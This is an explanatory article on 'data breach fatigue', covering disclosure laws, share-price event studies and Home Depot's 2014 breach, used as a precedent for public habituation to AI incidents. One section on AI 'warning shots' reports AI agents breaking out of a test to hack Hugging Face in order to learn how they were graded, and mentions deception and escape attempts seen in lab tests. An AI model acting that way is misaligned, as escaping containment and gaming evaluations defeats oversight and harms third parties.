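# Data breach fatigue as a precedent for habituation to AI incidents

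## What data breach fatigue means and why it is compared with AI incidents

Data breach fatigue is the claimed tendency of people to react less strongly to data breaches as breaches become more frequent. A data breach is unauthorized access to, or loss of, personal data that an organization holds, such as when thieves copy a retailer's card numbers or a hospital employee leaves a laptop full of patient files on a train. The usual claim is that news of breaches once alarmed customers and now barely interests them, and some versions extend this to journalists and investors.

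Some people expect that a small AI failure will push governments and companies to take precautions before a catastrophic one. Data breaches have provided hundreds of small, public failures a year, so how people responded to them is a natural place to look for a precedent.

### How disclosure became routine

Breaches became ordinary news in the United States largely because state laws made companies report them. California enacted the first such law in 2002, effective in 2003, and the other states followed over the next fifteen years. South Dakota and Alabama were the last, in March 2018, according to *One Is the Loneliest Number*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles. *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, which James Dempsey wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts laws in all fifty states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the Virgin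 Islands, and regards them as effectively a nationwide rule.

The details vary by state. Alabama's law covers the unauthorized acquisition of a person's name together with information such as a Social Security number. South Dakota requires a company to notify the people affected within 60 days of discovering a breach, and to notify the state as well if the breach involves more than 250 residents, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

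Breach notification laws rest on two ideas. The first is that people have a right to know when their data is stolen, so that someone whose Social Security number was taken can watch their credit file. The second is that publicity disciplines companies. When criminals use stolen data, much of the loss falls on customers and their banks, so the company that held the data has too little reason to spend money protecting it. Economists call this kind of cost to outsiders an externality. Disclosure is meant to shift some of the cost back to the company by prompting customers to leave and investors to sell, which gives that company and others watching a reason to invest in security.

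Security writer Bruce Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, wrote that the laws were meant to make companies deal with the true costs of breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) identifies companies' protection of their reputation and demand as the primary mechanism. According to Greenwood's *All For Naught* (2021), legislators said they wanted to create a market for privacy, in which consumers could choose companies that take better care of their data. These aims depend on customers and investors reacting to breach notices. If customers stay and investors keep their shares, a notice costs a careless company little more than the expense of sending it.

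The evidence that data breach disclosure laws work is thin. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated their effect using Federal Trade Commission data. An early version, reported by Schneier, compared states with and without a law between 2002 and 2007 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 2 percent. Greenwood later found no significant change in the number of breaches, the number of breached records or long-term identity theft, even where the laws let individuals sue. Neither result demonstrates fatigue, because the figures would be the same if customers had never reacted much, or if companies had spent more on security but thieves had become more skilled.

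### The phrase and the objections to it

The term "breach fatigue" comes from the security trade press. SC Media's 2011 editorial *Finding a cure for breach fatigue* already treats it as the experts' term for consumer apathy after many breaches. The editorial was skeptical, and suggested that incidents such as Sony's third exposure of customer data might be teaching some people to ask how companies store their information.

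The phrase spread after thieves took card data from the retailers Target and Home Depot. In November 2014, Dark Reading (2014) reported a survey of 1,000 consumers by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which only 14 percent cared enough about privacy for a breach to affect where they shopped or banked. It also described a poll of 4,000 people by Software Advice, a subsidiary of the research company Gartner, in which 77 percent did not know that eBay had suffered a breach. Daniel Humphries, an analyst at Software Advice, thought the public might have reached "peak breach". ConsumerAffairs' *Don't let "breach fatigue" leave you vulnerable to hackers and malware* noted that the data broker Experian forecast that fatigue would grow. By December 2016 the phrase was so common in headlines that the columnist in SecurityInfoWatch's *Cool as McCumber* (2016) apologized for using it again.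 Academics had taken it up by January 2018, when Claims Journal's *Data Breach Fatigue Detrimental to Cybercrime Prevention* (2018) described work by Rui Chen of Iowa State University and colleagues in San Antonio on why people do nothing after a breach.

Most of this early evidence doesn't establish fatigue, because fatigue means a decline over time and a single survey measures only one moment. The figure was 14 percent in 2014, but it might have been 50 percent or 10 percent ten years earlier. The Software Advice poll comes a little closer to showing a trend, because more people knew about the Target breach than about the larger and more recent one at Home Depot. But news of the Target breach had also had almost a year to spread.

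Some people in the industry rejected the idea outright. Security Magazine's *Dispelling the Dangerous Myth of Data Breach Fatigue* cites an Experian survey in which 72 percent of people whose data a company had lost updated their antivirus software, and one in five people who received a notice stopped doing business with the company. Experian has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells credit monitoring, which the article recommends that companies offer after a breach. The article also ends by directing readers to Experian's website. The figures seem at odds with Experian's own forecast of growing fatigue.

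The public relations firm Edelman raises a more useful objection, that the usual definition looks only at consumers. It argues that regulators have become more willing to punish companies over the same years. Even consumers may still react when the stolen data concerns their health or genes, which they cannot replace like a credit card. Edelman also has a commercial interest, since it sells reputation management, but anyone can check its claim about regulators against the fines.

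### Five explanations for a falling reaction

People use the phrase "data breach fatigue" to mean quite different things. FICO's *Are You Suffering from Breach Fatigue?* describes the public as both becoming desensitized to breaches and accepting them as inevitable. IAPP's *If Not All Data Breaches Are Created Equal* defines fatigue as ignoring or minimizing the consequences of a breach. Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* quotes researchers at the US standards agency NIST, who wrote of a "security fatigue" that causes "a sense of resignation and a loss of control". A person can be in any one of these states without the others, and a fall in the average response to breaches need not involve a state of mind at all.

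*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without changing. A person who has habituated to data breaches reacts less to the tenth notification letter than to the first, even though the news is the same. Repetition can also have the opposite effect, which psychologists call sensitization, where each new breach provokes a stronger response than the last. Finding out which of the two occurs requires experiments.

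*Resignation* is caring about a harm but not acting, because action seems useless. It often comes from perceived inevitability, the belief that the harm will happen whichever company a person uses. Someone who thinks every shop will eventually lose their card number sees no reason to change shops.

With *missing alternatives*, the customer has no acceptable competitor to switch to, or would find switching difficult or expensive. They may stay even if they are furious and quite sure that a rival would do better. For example, a patient may keep using a hospital because it is the only one in town.

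*Learning that harm is small* means reacting less because earlier incidents did little harm, which can be reasonable. About half of the people in the Ponemon survey that Dark Reading reported still shopped online but used a credit card more often than a debit card. With a credit card, a customer can dispute a false charge before any money leaves the checking account. A company that counted only lost customers would have missed this easy precaution and considered the shoppers apathetic.

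A *composition effect* is a fall in the average reaction caused by a change in the mix of incidents, while people's reactions to each kind of incident stay the same.

Each explanation has a test that the others would not be expected to pass in the same way:

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Does the same person respond less to the same news the tenth time, while rating the harm as highly as before? |
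| Resignation | Do people remain worried, and do they act once they see an action that works? |
| Missing alternatives | Do customers leave once a comparable competitor exists and switching is free? |
| Learning that harm is small | Do people who lost nothing in earlier breaches react less, while people who lost money do not? |
| Composition effect | Does the decline disappear when one compares breaches of the same size and type across years? |

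Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the survey figures above don't show which ones are. But each implies a different reaction to the next bad breach. If people have learned that the harm is small, an expensive breach should change their minds. If they lack alternatives, they would react once a new competitor offered one. If they are resigned, they might not react in either case.

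### How an average falls when nobody changes

An invented example illustrates the composition effect, the least intuitive of the five. Suppose every breach exposes either bank details, after which 10 percent of the company's customers leave, or only email addresses, after which 1 percent leave. These rates never change. In the first year, companies report ten breaches, eight of them involving bank details. Ten years later, a stricter law brings many small cases to light, and companies report eighty breaches, again with eight involving bank details.

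| | Bank-detail breaches (10% leave) | Email breaches (1% leave) | Average share who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 2 | (8 × 10 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 8.2% |
| Year 11 | 8 | 72 | (8 × 10 + 72 × 1) / 80 = 1.9% |

The average reaction has fallen by more than three quarters, although no customer has become more tolerant. The average could fall even if customers grew angrier over the decade. If 12 percent now left after losing their bank details, the average in year 11 would still be only 2.1 percent.

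The mix of breaches changes over time. FICO counted 1,060 breaches and about 34 million exposed records between the start of 2012 and October 2013, or roughly 32,000 records per breach. Security Magazine reports 781 breaches and 169 million people exposed for a later year, or roughly 216,000 people per breach. The average breach grew by this measure, although the two counts may follow different rules and a few enormous thefts can produce such a jump. A study that averages over all reported breaches in each period combines very different incidents, and disclosure laws with low thresholds add more small ones.

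### The warning-shot argument

An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system's behavior caused or nearly caused harm. A warning shot is a limited AI failure that could prompt precautions before a catastrophic one. The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano. Its example is an AI system that tries to take over a data center but is stopped before it does much damage. The explainer counts an event as a warning shot only if concern then rises sharply. The essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), objects that this is circular, because people are promising to believe in a danger once something makes them believe in it. Defining the term by the event alone, whatever the reaction, avoids this problem.

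The hopeful argument is roughly that weak AI systems will attempt harmful things and fail before strong ones can succeed. Some of these failures will be public and will persuade people who were unmoved by theoretical arguments, and governments will then act while there is still time. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that no such warnings would come, but *Preparing for a warning shot* considers that assumption weaker now, partly because AI abilities have turned out so uneven. *Warning shots*, an essay of August 2026, reports that many people hope for such a warning. It argues that none is needed, partly because concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026, though perhaps still not fast enough.

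The argument may apply to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test, its AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how the test was being graded. Fortune asked in the headline of *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) whether regulation would finally follow.

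People doubted the argument before the incident. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, disputes it in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025). She argues that an event can change someone's mind in this way only if it overturns a picture of the world they already have. ChatGPT's appearance did this for her and led her to change careers, but only after she had spent years thinking about what a computer that could talk would imply.

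Other skeptics say outright that repetition dulls the response. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names the problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. It says that someone easily alarmed raises each alarm too early, others correctly dismiss it, and society keeps dismissing it after the technology has caught up. Another page on the site, *Will there be warning shots?*, calls the response to deception and escape attempts by AI systems in laboratory tests "a collective shrug" and predicts that slightly better attempts will not make the news. Gwern compares the pattern to industrial accidents, where workers see one fault after another do no harm and conclude that the faults are safe.

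Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) lists several earlier AI hacking cases that drew little response. It then examines why the Hugging Face break-in, which it treats as hardly a new kind of incident, brought letters from a congressional subcommittee and fifteen state attorneys general.

Few people have directly compared habituation to AI incidents with data breach fatigue. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) comes closest. The post sets out conditions for a warning shot to work, including that it be sudden and unexpected. It argues that because cyberattacks have such a long history, audiences may already be "frog-boiled", or gradually desensitized, when attacks use AI. Its examples are mostly attacks on power grids, pipelines and government agencies, and it does not use the data breach research on customers or share prices.

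Privacy professionals once made their own version of the warning-shot argument, that serious incidents can prompt government action. IAPP's *Data breach fatigue, Ralph Nader and what it could mean* called fatigue "a double-edged sword" because consumers might stop caring, or the massive breaches might continue until Congress finally acted.

Writers on AI incidents mix different explanations, much as writers on data breaches did. The industrial workers Gwern describes have wrongly learned that harm is small. The Lemoine effect also works through learning, but from false alarms. Frog-boiling resembles habituation, but habituation in the strict sense concerns a stimulus that stays the same, whereas the water keeps getting hotter.

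## Share prices after breach announcements: has the reaction shrunk?

Breach notification laws rely on both investors and customers to punish careless companies. Investors' reactions are better recorded because shares have a price on every trading day, so researchers can compare the fall after a breach in 2005 with the fall after one in 2020. Several have used event studies, which measure how far a share price departs from its expected path around an announcement, and concluded that the falls have become smaller.

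### How an event study works

Shares in a breached company may fall simply because the whole market fell that day. Researchers use an event study to try to remove this part of the movement. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, using a period of trading before the announcement called the estimation window. From that relationship, they calculate an expected return for each day in the event window, which is the period around the announcement. The actual return minus the expected return is the *abnormal return*, and the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window is the *cumulative abnormal return*.

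A common way to calculate the expected return is the market model:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. In *The Impact Of Repeated Data Breach Events On Organisations' Market Value*, Schatz and Bashroush estimated both from trading between 121 and 3 days before each breach. Their event window ran from two days before the announcement to two days after, because the security press often reports a breach before larger outlets do. Many recent studies instead use a three-factor model, which also accounts for differences in return between small and large companies, and between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to book value.

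Take an invented retailer worth $20 billion, with an α of 0.02 percent and a β of 1.2, that announces a breach:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.50% | 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.50 = +0.62% | +0.40% | −0.22% |
| Announcement | −0.50% | 0.02 − 1.2 × 0.50 = −0.58% | −1.60% | −1.02% |
| Day after | +1.00% | 0.02 + 1.2 × 1.00 = +1.22% | +1.30% | +0.08% |

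The cumulative abnormal return is −1.16 percent, or a loss of $232 million. The shares ended the three days slightly higher than they began, so anyone who looked only at the price would have thought investors had ignored the breach.

A single share price moves for many reasons, so researchers average over many breaches and test whether the result could be due to chance. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 news reports of cyberattacks on companies listed in the United States. The average three-day cumulative abnormal return was −0.30 percent, but individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.80 percent. Dividing 3.80 by the square root of 776 gives a standard error of 0.14, so the average is about 2.2 standard errors below zero. Researchers usually require about 2 to call a result statistically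 significant.

With only 43 events and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.58 percentage points, so shares would have to fall by more than 1.1 percent on average for the fall to be distinguishable from chance. Several of the early studies were about this size, and those that report no significant reaction may have had too few events to detect a small one.

### The evidence for a weaker reaction

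Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied security breaches that newspapers had reported, 43 of them according to *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*. Like many later researchers, they counted incidents that exposed no confidential information as breaches. They found only limited evidence that share prices fell overall. Prices fell clearly when someone had gained unauthorized access to confidential data, and showed no significant reaction otherwise. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) pointed out in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* that the result for confidential data rests on 11 cases.

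Acquisti and colleagues studied only exposures of personal data, including those caused by lost equipment and stolen laptops as well as hacking. Shares fell significantly on the day of the announcement and a little further the next day, after which the effect shrank and was no longer significant. Shares in ChoicePoint, a data broker that had let criminals obtain consumers' credit reports, fell from $46.01 to $37.64 within weeks in 2005 but had recovered a year later. The researchers were already asking whether "privacy fatigue" was emerging as breaches multiplied, and they planned to test whether investors reacted differently to breaches after ChoicePoint's.

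The first signs of a decline appeared in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007), which found no significant loss overall, but larger losses during the internet boom of the late 1990s than afterward. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011), three of the four researchers behind the 2003 study, then split a longer sample at the attacks of September 11, 2001, and found that the later breaches had a significantly smaller effect on returns over three days. They thought investors had lowered their estimate of what a breach costs after reading about many breaches that did companies no obvious lasting damage. As possible reasons, they suggested that companies had become better at repairing the damage, or that investors had come to think customers were less likely to leave.

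Neither reason is habituation. If companies recover faster, breaches do less harm, and investors are right to react less. Investors who react less because they expect customers to stay have changed their forecast of customers' behavior, regardless of how they feel about breaches themselves.

Falling valuations could also explain the early decline. During the boom, the prices of internet companies rested on hopes of rapid growth, and bad news could hurt them badly. *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough, 2010) found that companies with a high market value relative to their book value lost more after a breach. When valuations fell after the boom, losses from breaches would probably have shrunk even if investors' view of security had stayed the same. September 2001 came soon after the boom ended, so a split at that date can't easily separate the effect of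 lower valuations from a change in investors' view of security. Kannan and colleagues also found a negative bias in returns after the September attacks, which fits poorly with the idea that investors relaxed at that point.

Gatzlaff and McCullough studied 77 exposures of customer or employee data from the start of 2004 to the end of 2006, and found that the market reaction was more significant in the most recent part of the sample. Companies that gave fewer details about the breach also lost more. The ChoicePoint case, in the middle of this period, prompted states to pursue disclosure laws more aggressively, so investors may have expected each breach to cost more in notices, lawsuits and fines. In the data, this would look like sensitization, the opposite of habituation, even if investors' response to a given expected cost had not changed.

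Later studies often found very little reaction. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) compared breached companies with similar ones that had no breach. Shares in the breached companies lost less than 0.3 percent on average in a short window around the announcement, and the difference disappeared within days. The two groups also had similar sales growth, profitability and audit fees afterward. The exceptions were a few catastrophic breaches. *Are Shareholders Indifferent To Data Breaches?* (Islam and Walter) reports much the same for 92 large breaches between 2015 and 2020. Only companies whose core business involved both financial and personal data, such as Equifax and Capital One, lost a substantial part of their value.

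Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, claim most directly that the reaction has shrunk. They applied the three-factor model to breaches between 2013 and 2021 at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found a significantly weaker reaction than earlier researchers had. They took this to confirm that consumers' perception of breaches had shifted, and argued that regulators could no longer leave deterrence to the market.

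That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Share prices reflect what investors expect a breach to cost, which depends only partly on consumers' perceptions. The comparison is also with samples from other studies, many of which included smaller companies. Gatzlaff and McCullough had already found that large companies lose proportionately less, so a sample limited to the S&P 500 should show a weak reaction in any decade.

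### Evidence for a stronger reaction

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali seem at first to contradict this. Between 2012 and 2022, companies in their sample lost an average of 0.15 percent on the day of the news, which they convert to $309 million. They also report that the reaction was stronger after June 2015, when the US government's personnel agency disclosed a huge theft of records. They suggest the theft made investors more aware of how much damage a breach could do.

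The evidence for this increase is weak. Only 81 of the 776 incidents came before June 2015. Shares lost 0.08 percent on the day in the early period and 0.16 percent in the later one. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points for the difference, which is larger than the difference itself. The comparison around the COVID-19 pandemic has the same problem. The paper describes the reaction as more pronounced before 2020, but the average loss on the day was 0.15 percent in both periods. The result for the later period is not statistically significant because it rests on fewer than half as many incidents and because returns varied more between incidents.

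Together, these comparisons show no detectable trend from 2012 to 2022. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues tested this more directly in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. They estimated a separate effect for each of the same years, using 167 incidents at North American companies, and found no steady rise or fall. They contrast this with the earlier decline that Gordon and colleagues reported.

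In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, first-time victims lost 0.79 percent over three days, while repeat victims lost only 0.14 percent. The gap is suggestive but falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers argue that companies often replace managers and improve security after a first attack, and that investors have already allowed for the risk of another. Repeat victims may also tend to be the largest companies, which lose less in any case. If general fatigue were the cause, first-time victims in 2022 should have lost little as well, since investors had by then read about thousands of breaches elsewhere.

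Schatz and Bashroush had looked at the same question with 25 companies, each breached twice. The earlier breach lowered share prices by an average of 2.38 percent over five days, but the average would be about 1.6 percent without the hotel company Wyndham, which lost 22 percent. Schatz and Bashroush drew no strong conclusion from so few cases, but thought the link between breaches and share prices was clearest for recurring breaches, which is roughly the opposite of what the larger sample suggests.

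### Percentages and dollars

Two studies that reached opposite conclusions measured almost the same loss. Richardson and colleagues found a short-term loss of under 0.3 percent and concluded that breaches barely matter to the affected companies. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a three-day loss of 0.30 percent but concluded that investors penalize companies heavily. The second result sounds much larger because the average company in the sample was worth $206 billion, and 0.15 percent of that is $309 million.

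Dollar losses therefore depend as much on the size of the company as on how its investors react. A company worth $5 billion whose shares fall by 2 percent loses $100 million. The $309 million loss is three times as large, but the percentage fall was less than a tenth as large. Rising share prices can also increase dollar losses over time. If a company triples in value while the percentage reaction to a breach halves, the dollar loss grows by half.

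Another problem with the $309 million figure is that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali multiply the average percentage loss by the average market value. This gives the average dollar loss only if large and small companies lose the same percentage. But in their sample, when widely read media reported the attack, companies with below-median assets lost 0.79 percent over three days, while those above the median lost only 0.06 percent. If a company worth $10 billion lost 0.79 percent and one worth $400 billion lost 0.06 percent, they would lose $79 million and $240 million, an average of about $160 million. Multiplying their average percentage loss by their average value would give about $870 million.

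A few giant companies can dominate the average dollar loss even without this mistake. Maréchal and colleagues put the average loss from a data breach at $1.9 billion and the median at $105 million.

The percentage loss is the better measure of fatigue because it shows how seriously investors take a breach relative to everything else they know about the company. Dollars matter more for deterrence, since security budgets are also in dollars. A loss of $300 million would justify a lot of security spending if directors believed it would prevent the loss. But they may never notice the loss, because an average drop of 0.3 percent over three days is less than a tenth of the ordinary spread in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's results.

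### Does a smaller fall mean that investors are tired?

Samples have changed so much that we can learn little about investors by comparing one study with another. Maréchal and colleagues and Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali both covered 2012 to 2022, with a three-day window and a three-factor model, but one team found an average loss of 0.74 percent and the other 0.30 percent. Maréchal and colleagues started with more than 106,000 headlines and kept only those that first reported an incident, usually at least two months apart for the same company. *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) used an even stricter filter, which reduced 267 attacks between 2004 and 2019 to 58 confirmed first announcements of deliberate attacks. These companies' shares returned an average of −0.9 percent on the day of the announcement, after subtracting the interest on safe government debt. Choices like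 these can change the result by more than the decline that fatigue is supposed to explain.

Statistical corrections also change the result. Companies that suffer cyberattacks tend to be similar, so their shares move together, and an attack on one may affect the share prices of the others. Once Maréchal and colleagues allowed for this, and for the extra volatility that attacks cause, the average share-price reaction across all attacks was no longer distinguishable from zero. Data breaches stood out, with losses of about 1.3 percent, though the evidence for that is only moderately strong.

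Larger samples could by themselves make the reaction appear to shrink. In a sample of a few dozen breaches, only a large average loss is statistically significant, and journals have tended to prefer significant results. The first published estimates are therefore likely to be too high, and later estimates from larger samples will be lower even if investors react the same way. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, cite an early estimate by Garg and colleagues of 4.7 percent over three days. According to Acquisti and colleagues, that team's comparison of stolen card data with other customer data used eight incidents.

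Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the researchers at least applied the same rules to early and late breaches. McShane and Nguyen, in *Time-varying effects of cyberattacks on firm value*, made one of the few attempts to trace the reaction over a whole decade. Set beside the others, it gives a rather untidy history:

| Study | Sample | How the reaction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Internet boom and the years after | Weaker after the boom |
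| Gordon and colleagues | Before and after September 2001 | Weaker in the later period |
| Gatzlaff and McCullough | 77 events, 2004 to 2006 | Stronger toward the end |
| McShane and Nguyen | 536 announcements, 2007 to 2016 | Volatile, then increasingly negative, then more moderate |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 reports, 2012 to 2022 | Slightly stronger after June 2015, within the range of chance |
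| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents, 2012 to 2022 | No trend |

The early fall, the later rises and the flat decade after 2012 can all be real, since they cover different years. Together they are hard to reconcile with a reaction that fades steadily as breaches accumulate. Breaches were far more familiar in 2006 than in 2003, yet the reaction seems to have grown.

#### A different mix of breaches

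Even within one study, the kinds of breach may change from year to year. The slides *Risk Management Reputation and Cyber attacks* separate 118 attacks in which companies lost financial information from 47 in which they didn't. Shares fell by 1.09 percent over three days in the first group and by 0.23 percent in the second. The difference isn't statistically significant over three days and is only weakly significant over five, but it is consistent with what Campbell and colleagues found for confidential data.

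If these figures are right, the average fall in share price depends a good deal on the mix of attacks. Attacks with financial losses made up 72 percent of the sample, which gives an average fall of 0.84 percent. If they had made up 30 percent, the average would have been 0.49 percent, with no change in how investors reacted to either kind. Minor breaches brought to light by disclosure laws would add to this composition effect, as would repeat attacks, if repeat victims really do lose less.

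#### Announcements on busy days

Companies have some choice about when to announce a breach. TUM's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022) gives the reporting deadline in US states as 30 to 90 days, compared with 72 hours in the European Union. A company can use this time to wait for a day when journalists and analysts are busy with something else.

In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) tested whether companies time breach announcements for busy news days, using more than 8,000 breaches announced between 2008 and 2018. They used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how much business news there was each day. Because a company could announce on a busy day by chance, they focused on predictably busy days, such as those when many companies report their quarterly results. On days when this predictable news was one standard deviation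 heavier than usual, companies announced 4.44 percent more breaches. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches, those with internal causes, and those that exposed health data or login credentials.

The median loss in market value was $347 million for breaches announced on days with an average amount of news, and $85 million when the news was one standard deviation busier. Foerderer and Schuetz suggest that strategic timing of announcements might explain why earlier studies disagreed. They recommended that US lawmakers cut the deadline to three days, according to INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022).

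Timing probably explains less of the weak average than these figures suggest. An announcement on a busy day costs a company about 75 percent less, but only about 4 percent more announcements fall on such days. If half of all days were average and half were busy, with equal numbers of announcements on each, the typical loss would be $216 million, treating the medians as averages. If busy days instead had 4.44 percent more announcements than average days, the loss would fall to about $213 million. The effect would be larger for the severe breaches that companies time more carefully, but it would still have to grow over the years to make share-price reactions shrink, and Foerderer and Schuetz's headline results don't show that it did.

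Their finding about attention is more relevant to fatigue. Between 2008 and 2018, long after breaches became common, investors still reacted when they had little else to read. Habituated investors would have reacted weakly even when a breach had their full attention. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali similarly found that shares fell by 0.41 percent over three days when national or global media reported an attack, and by an insignificant 0.05 percent when only less influential outlets did.

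#### Insurance and expected breaches

Insurance can shrink the reaction even if attention and attitudes stay the same. If an insurer pays for the investigation, the notices and some of the lawsuits, shareholders lose less, and the share price should fall less. Islam and Walter mention insurance as a possible reason for the small reactions they found, though they note it wouldn't cover everything. A test would have to compare insured and uninsured companies after similar breaches.

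A second possibility is that investors increasingly expect breaches. Share prices respond only to the part of the news that investors did not already expect. Suppose a breach costs a company 1 percent of its value, and investors think it has a 10 percent chance of happening. The share price already includes a loss of 0.1 percent, so it falls a further 0.9 percent on the announcement. If investors instead put the chance at 60 percent, the price already includes a loss of 0.6 percent and falls only 0.4 percent on the announcement. The reaction is less than half as large, even though investors think a breach is just as costly as before.

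If investors already pay less for shares because they expect breaches, they see breaches as somewhat inevitable but are not resigned to them. An event study would miss the earlier fall in price because it happened gradually rather than on a particular date. Maréchal and colleagues cite four studies that find some such allowance for cyber risk in share prices. This allowance would also explain why repeat victims lose less than first-time victims.

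#### Learning that breaches cost companies little

Gordon and colleagues' idea that investors learned from earlier breaches has the most support. Islam and Walter raise it again for the years after 2015, writing that investors may have "learned" to ignore breaches because past breaches had moved share prices so little. We can partly check whether investors were right by looking at the companies' later accounts, where any real costs that investors overlooked because of fatigue should appear.

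Data breaches mostly don't reduce companies' later earnings. Richardson and colleagues found no difference in later sales or profits. Mutallimov and colleagues followed 338 cyber incidents between 2014 and 2025 through companies' quarterly accounts, comparing each company with a similar one that had no incident. After a data breach, liabilities rose by as much as 13 percent as companies borrowed or took on other obligations, and their assets grew too, but operating income showed no lasting decline. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's systems and demand payment, did reduce operating income, most clearly three and four quarters after the attack. Investors may therefore be right to react little when a customer list is stolen, but it would be a mistake to react the same way to a ransomware attack.

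However, Maréchal and colleagues cite a study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that breached companies' shares lagged by 3.5 percent over the following year and that breached banks lost deposits. If this holds generally, investors underestimate breaches at first and correct themselves slowly, which is closer to what fatigue would predict. But a fall over a year is harder to attribute to a breach than a fall over three days, because many other events affect the company in that time.

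Even if investors are right, they have learned only that breaches cost the company itself little. Richardson and colleagues cite an official estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $106 billion in 2016, and conclude that much of the burden falls on the wider economy and private citizens. They also quote a Sony security executive who said, "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." The calculation makes sense for Sony, but it leaves out its customers' losses. Disclosure laws were supposed to correct this externality, and a small fall in the share price does very little towards that.

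A breached company loses little market value partly because its customers don't punish it. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, separated the direct costs of a breach from any further loss in market value, which they attributed to damaged reputation. On average, companies that lost customer data suffered no further loss, but companies that lost their employees' data did. The result for customer data fits Gordon and colleagues' second reason, that investors no longer expect customers to leave. But if investors correctly predict that customers will stay, the share price will be the same whether those customers are indifferent, resigned or unable to find another supplier. Sales figures, such as Home Depot's after its 2014 breach, show more directly what customers did.

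## Home Depot, 2014: did customers go to the competitor?

In 2014 thieves used a supplier's stolen login to enter the network of Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer in the United States. They installed malware on the cash registers to copy the card details of paying customers. Home Depot estimated that the thieves took 56 million credit and debit card numbers over several months, the largest such theft from a retailer up to that time. The company apparently didn't know about it until September 2, when the security journalist Brian Krebs broke the news.

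Shoppers had heard about a similar breach the previous winter, when attackers stole 40 million card numbers and 70 million customer records from Target (Lemos, 2014, *Many Americans Say They Will Avoid Breached Retailers, Study Shows*). The malware at Home Depot was a variant of the one used at Target, so Home Depot had apparently not learned much from that breach. On September 18, Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits, liabilities and repair costs but did not mention losing customers.

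Home Depot's customers could leave unusually easily. They had no contracts tying them to the store, and many had a branch of Lowe's, the main US rival, a few miles away. This makes the 2014 breach a good test of whether customers punish careless companies.

### Comparing stores with and without a Lowe's nearby

In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang looked for signs of this punishment in debit-card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores in five eastern and midwestern states. The purchases were all processed by one large US bank. The data ran from June 30 to November 16, 2014, covering nine weeks before the news and eleven weeks from the news onward.

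Comparing Home Depot's sales before and after September 2 wouldn't isolate the breach's effect, because home improvement sales change with the seasons. Lowe's couldn't serve as a benchmark either, because a customer who left Home Depot would probably go there. That would lower sales at one chain and raise them at the other, so the comparison would count the loss twice.

Instead, the researchers compared Home Depot's stores with each other. Of these, 188 had a Lowe's within three miles, which the researchers judged would usually add less than 15 minutes to the drive. The other 114 had no Lowe's that close, so the researchers expected even annoyed customers to keep shopping there. If customers punished Home Depot by switching to Lowe's, sales should have fallen more at the 188 stores than at the other 114.

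This method is called difference-in-differences, because it takes the change over time in each group and then the difference between the two changes. The equation is:

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ (Nearᵢ × Postₜ) + θᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the natural logarithm of sales at store *i* in week *t*. With logarithms, a coefficient of −0.05 means a fall of about 5 percent, whatever the size of the store.
- β₀ is a constant, the starting level from which the other terms depart.
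- Nearᵢ is 1 if store *i* has a Lowe's within three miles and 0 if it doesn't.
- Postₜ is 1 from the week of the news onward and 0 before. The product Nearᵢ × Postₜ is therefore 1 only for stores near a Lowe's after the news.
- β₁ is the number the researchers wanted: the extra change in sales at stores near a Lowe's.
- θᵢ covers whatever is permanently different about store *i*, such as its size or the wealth of the neighborhood.
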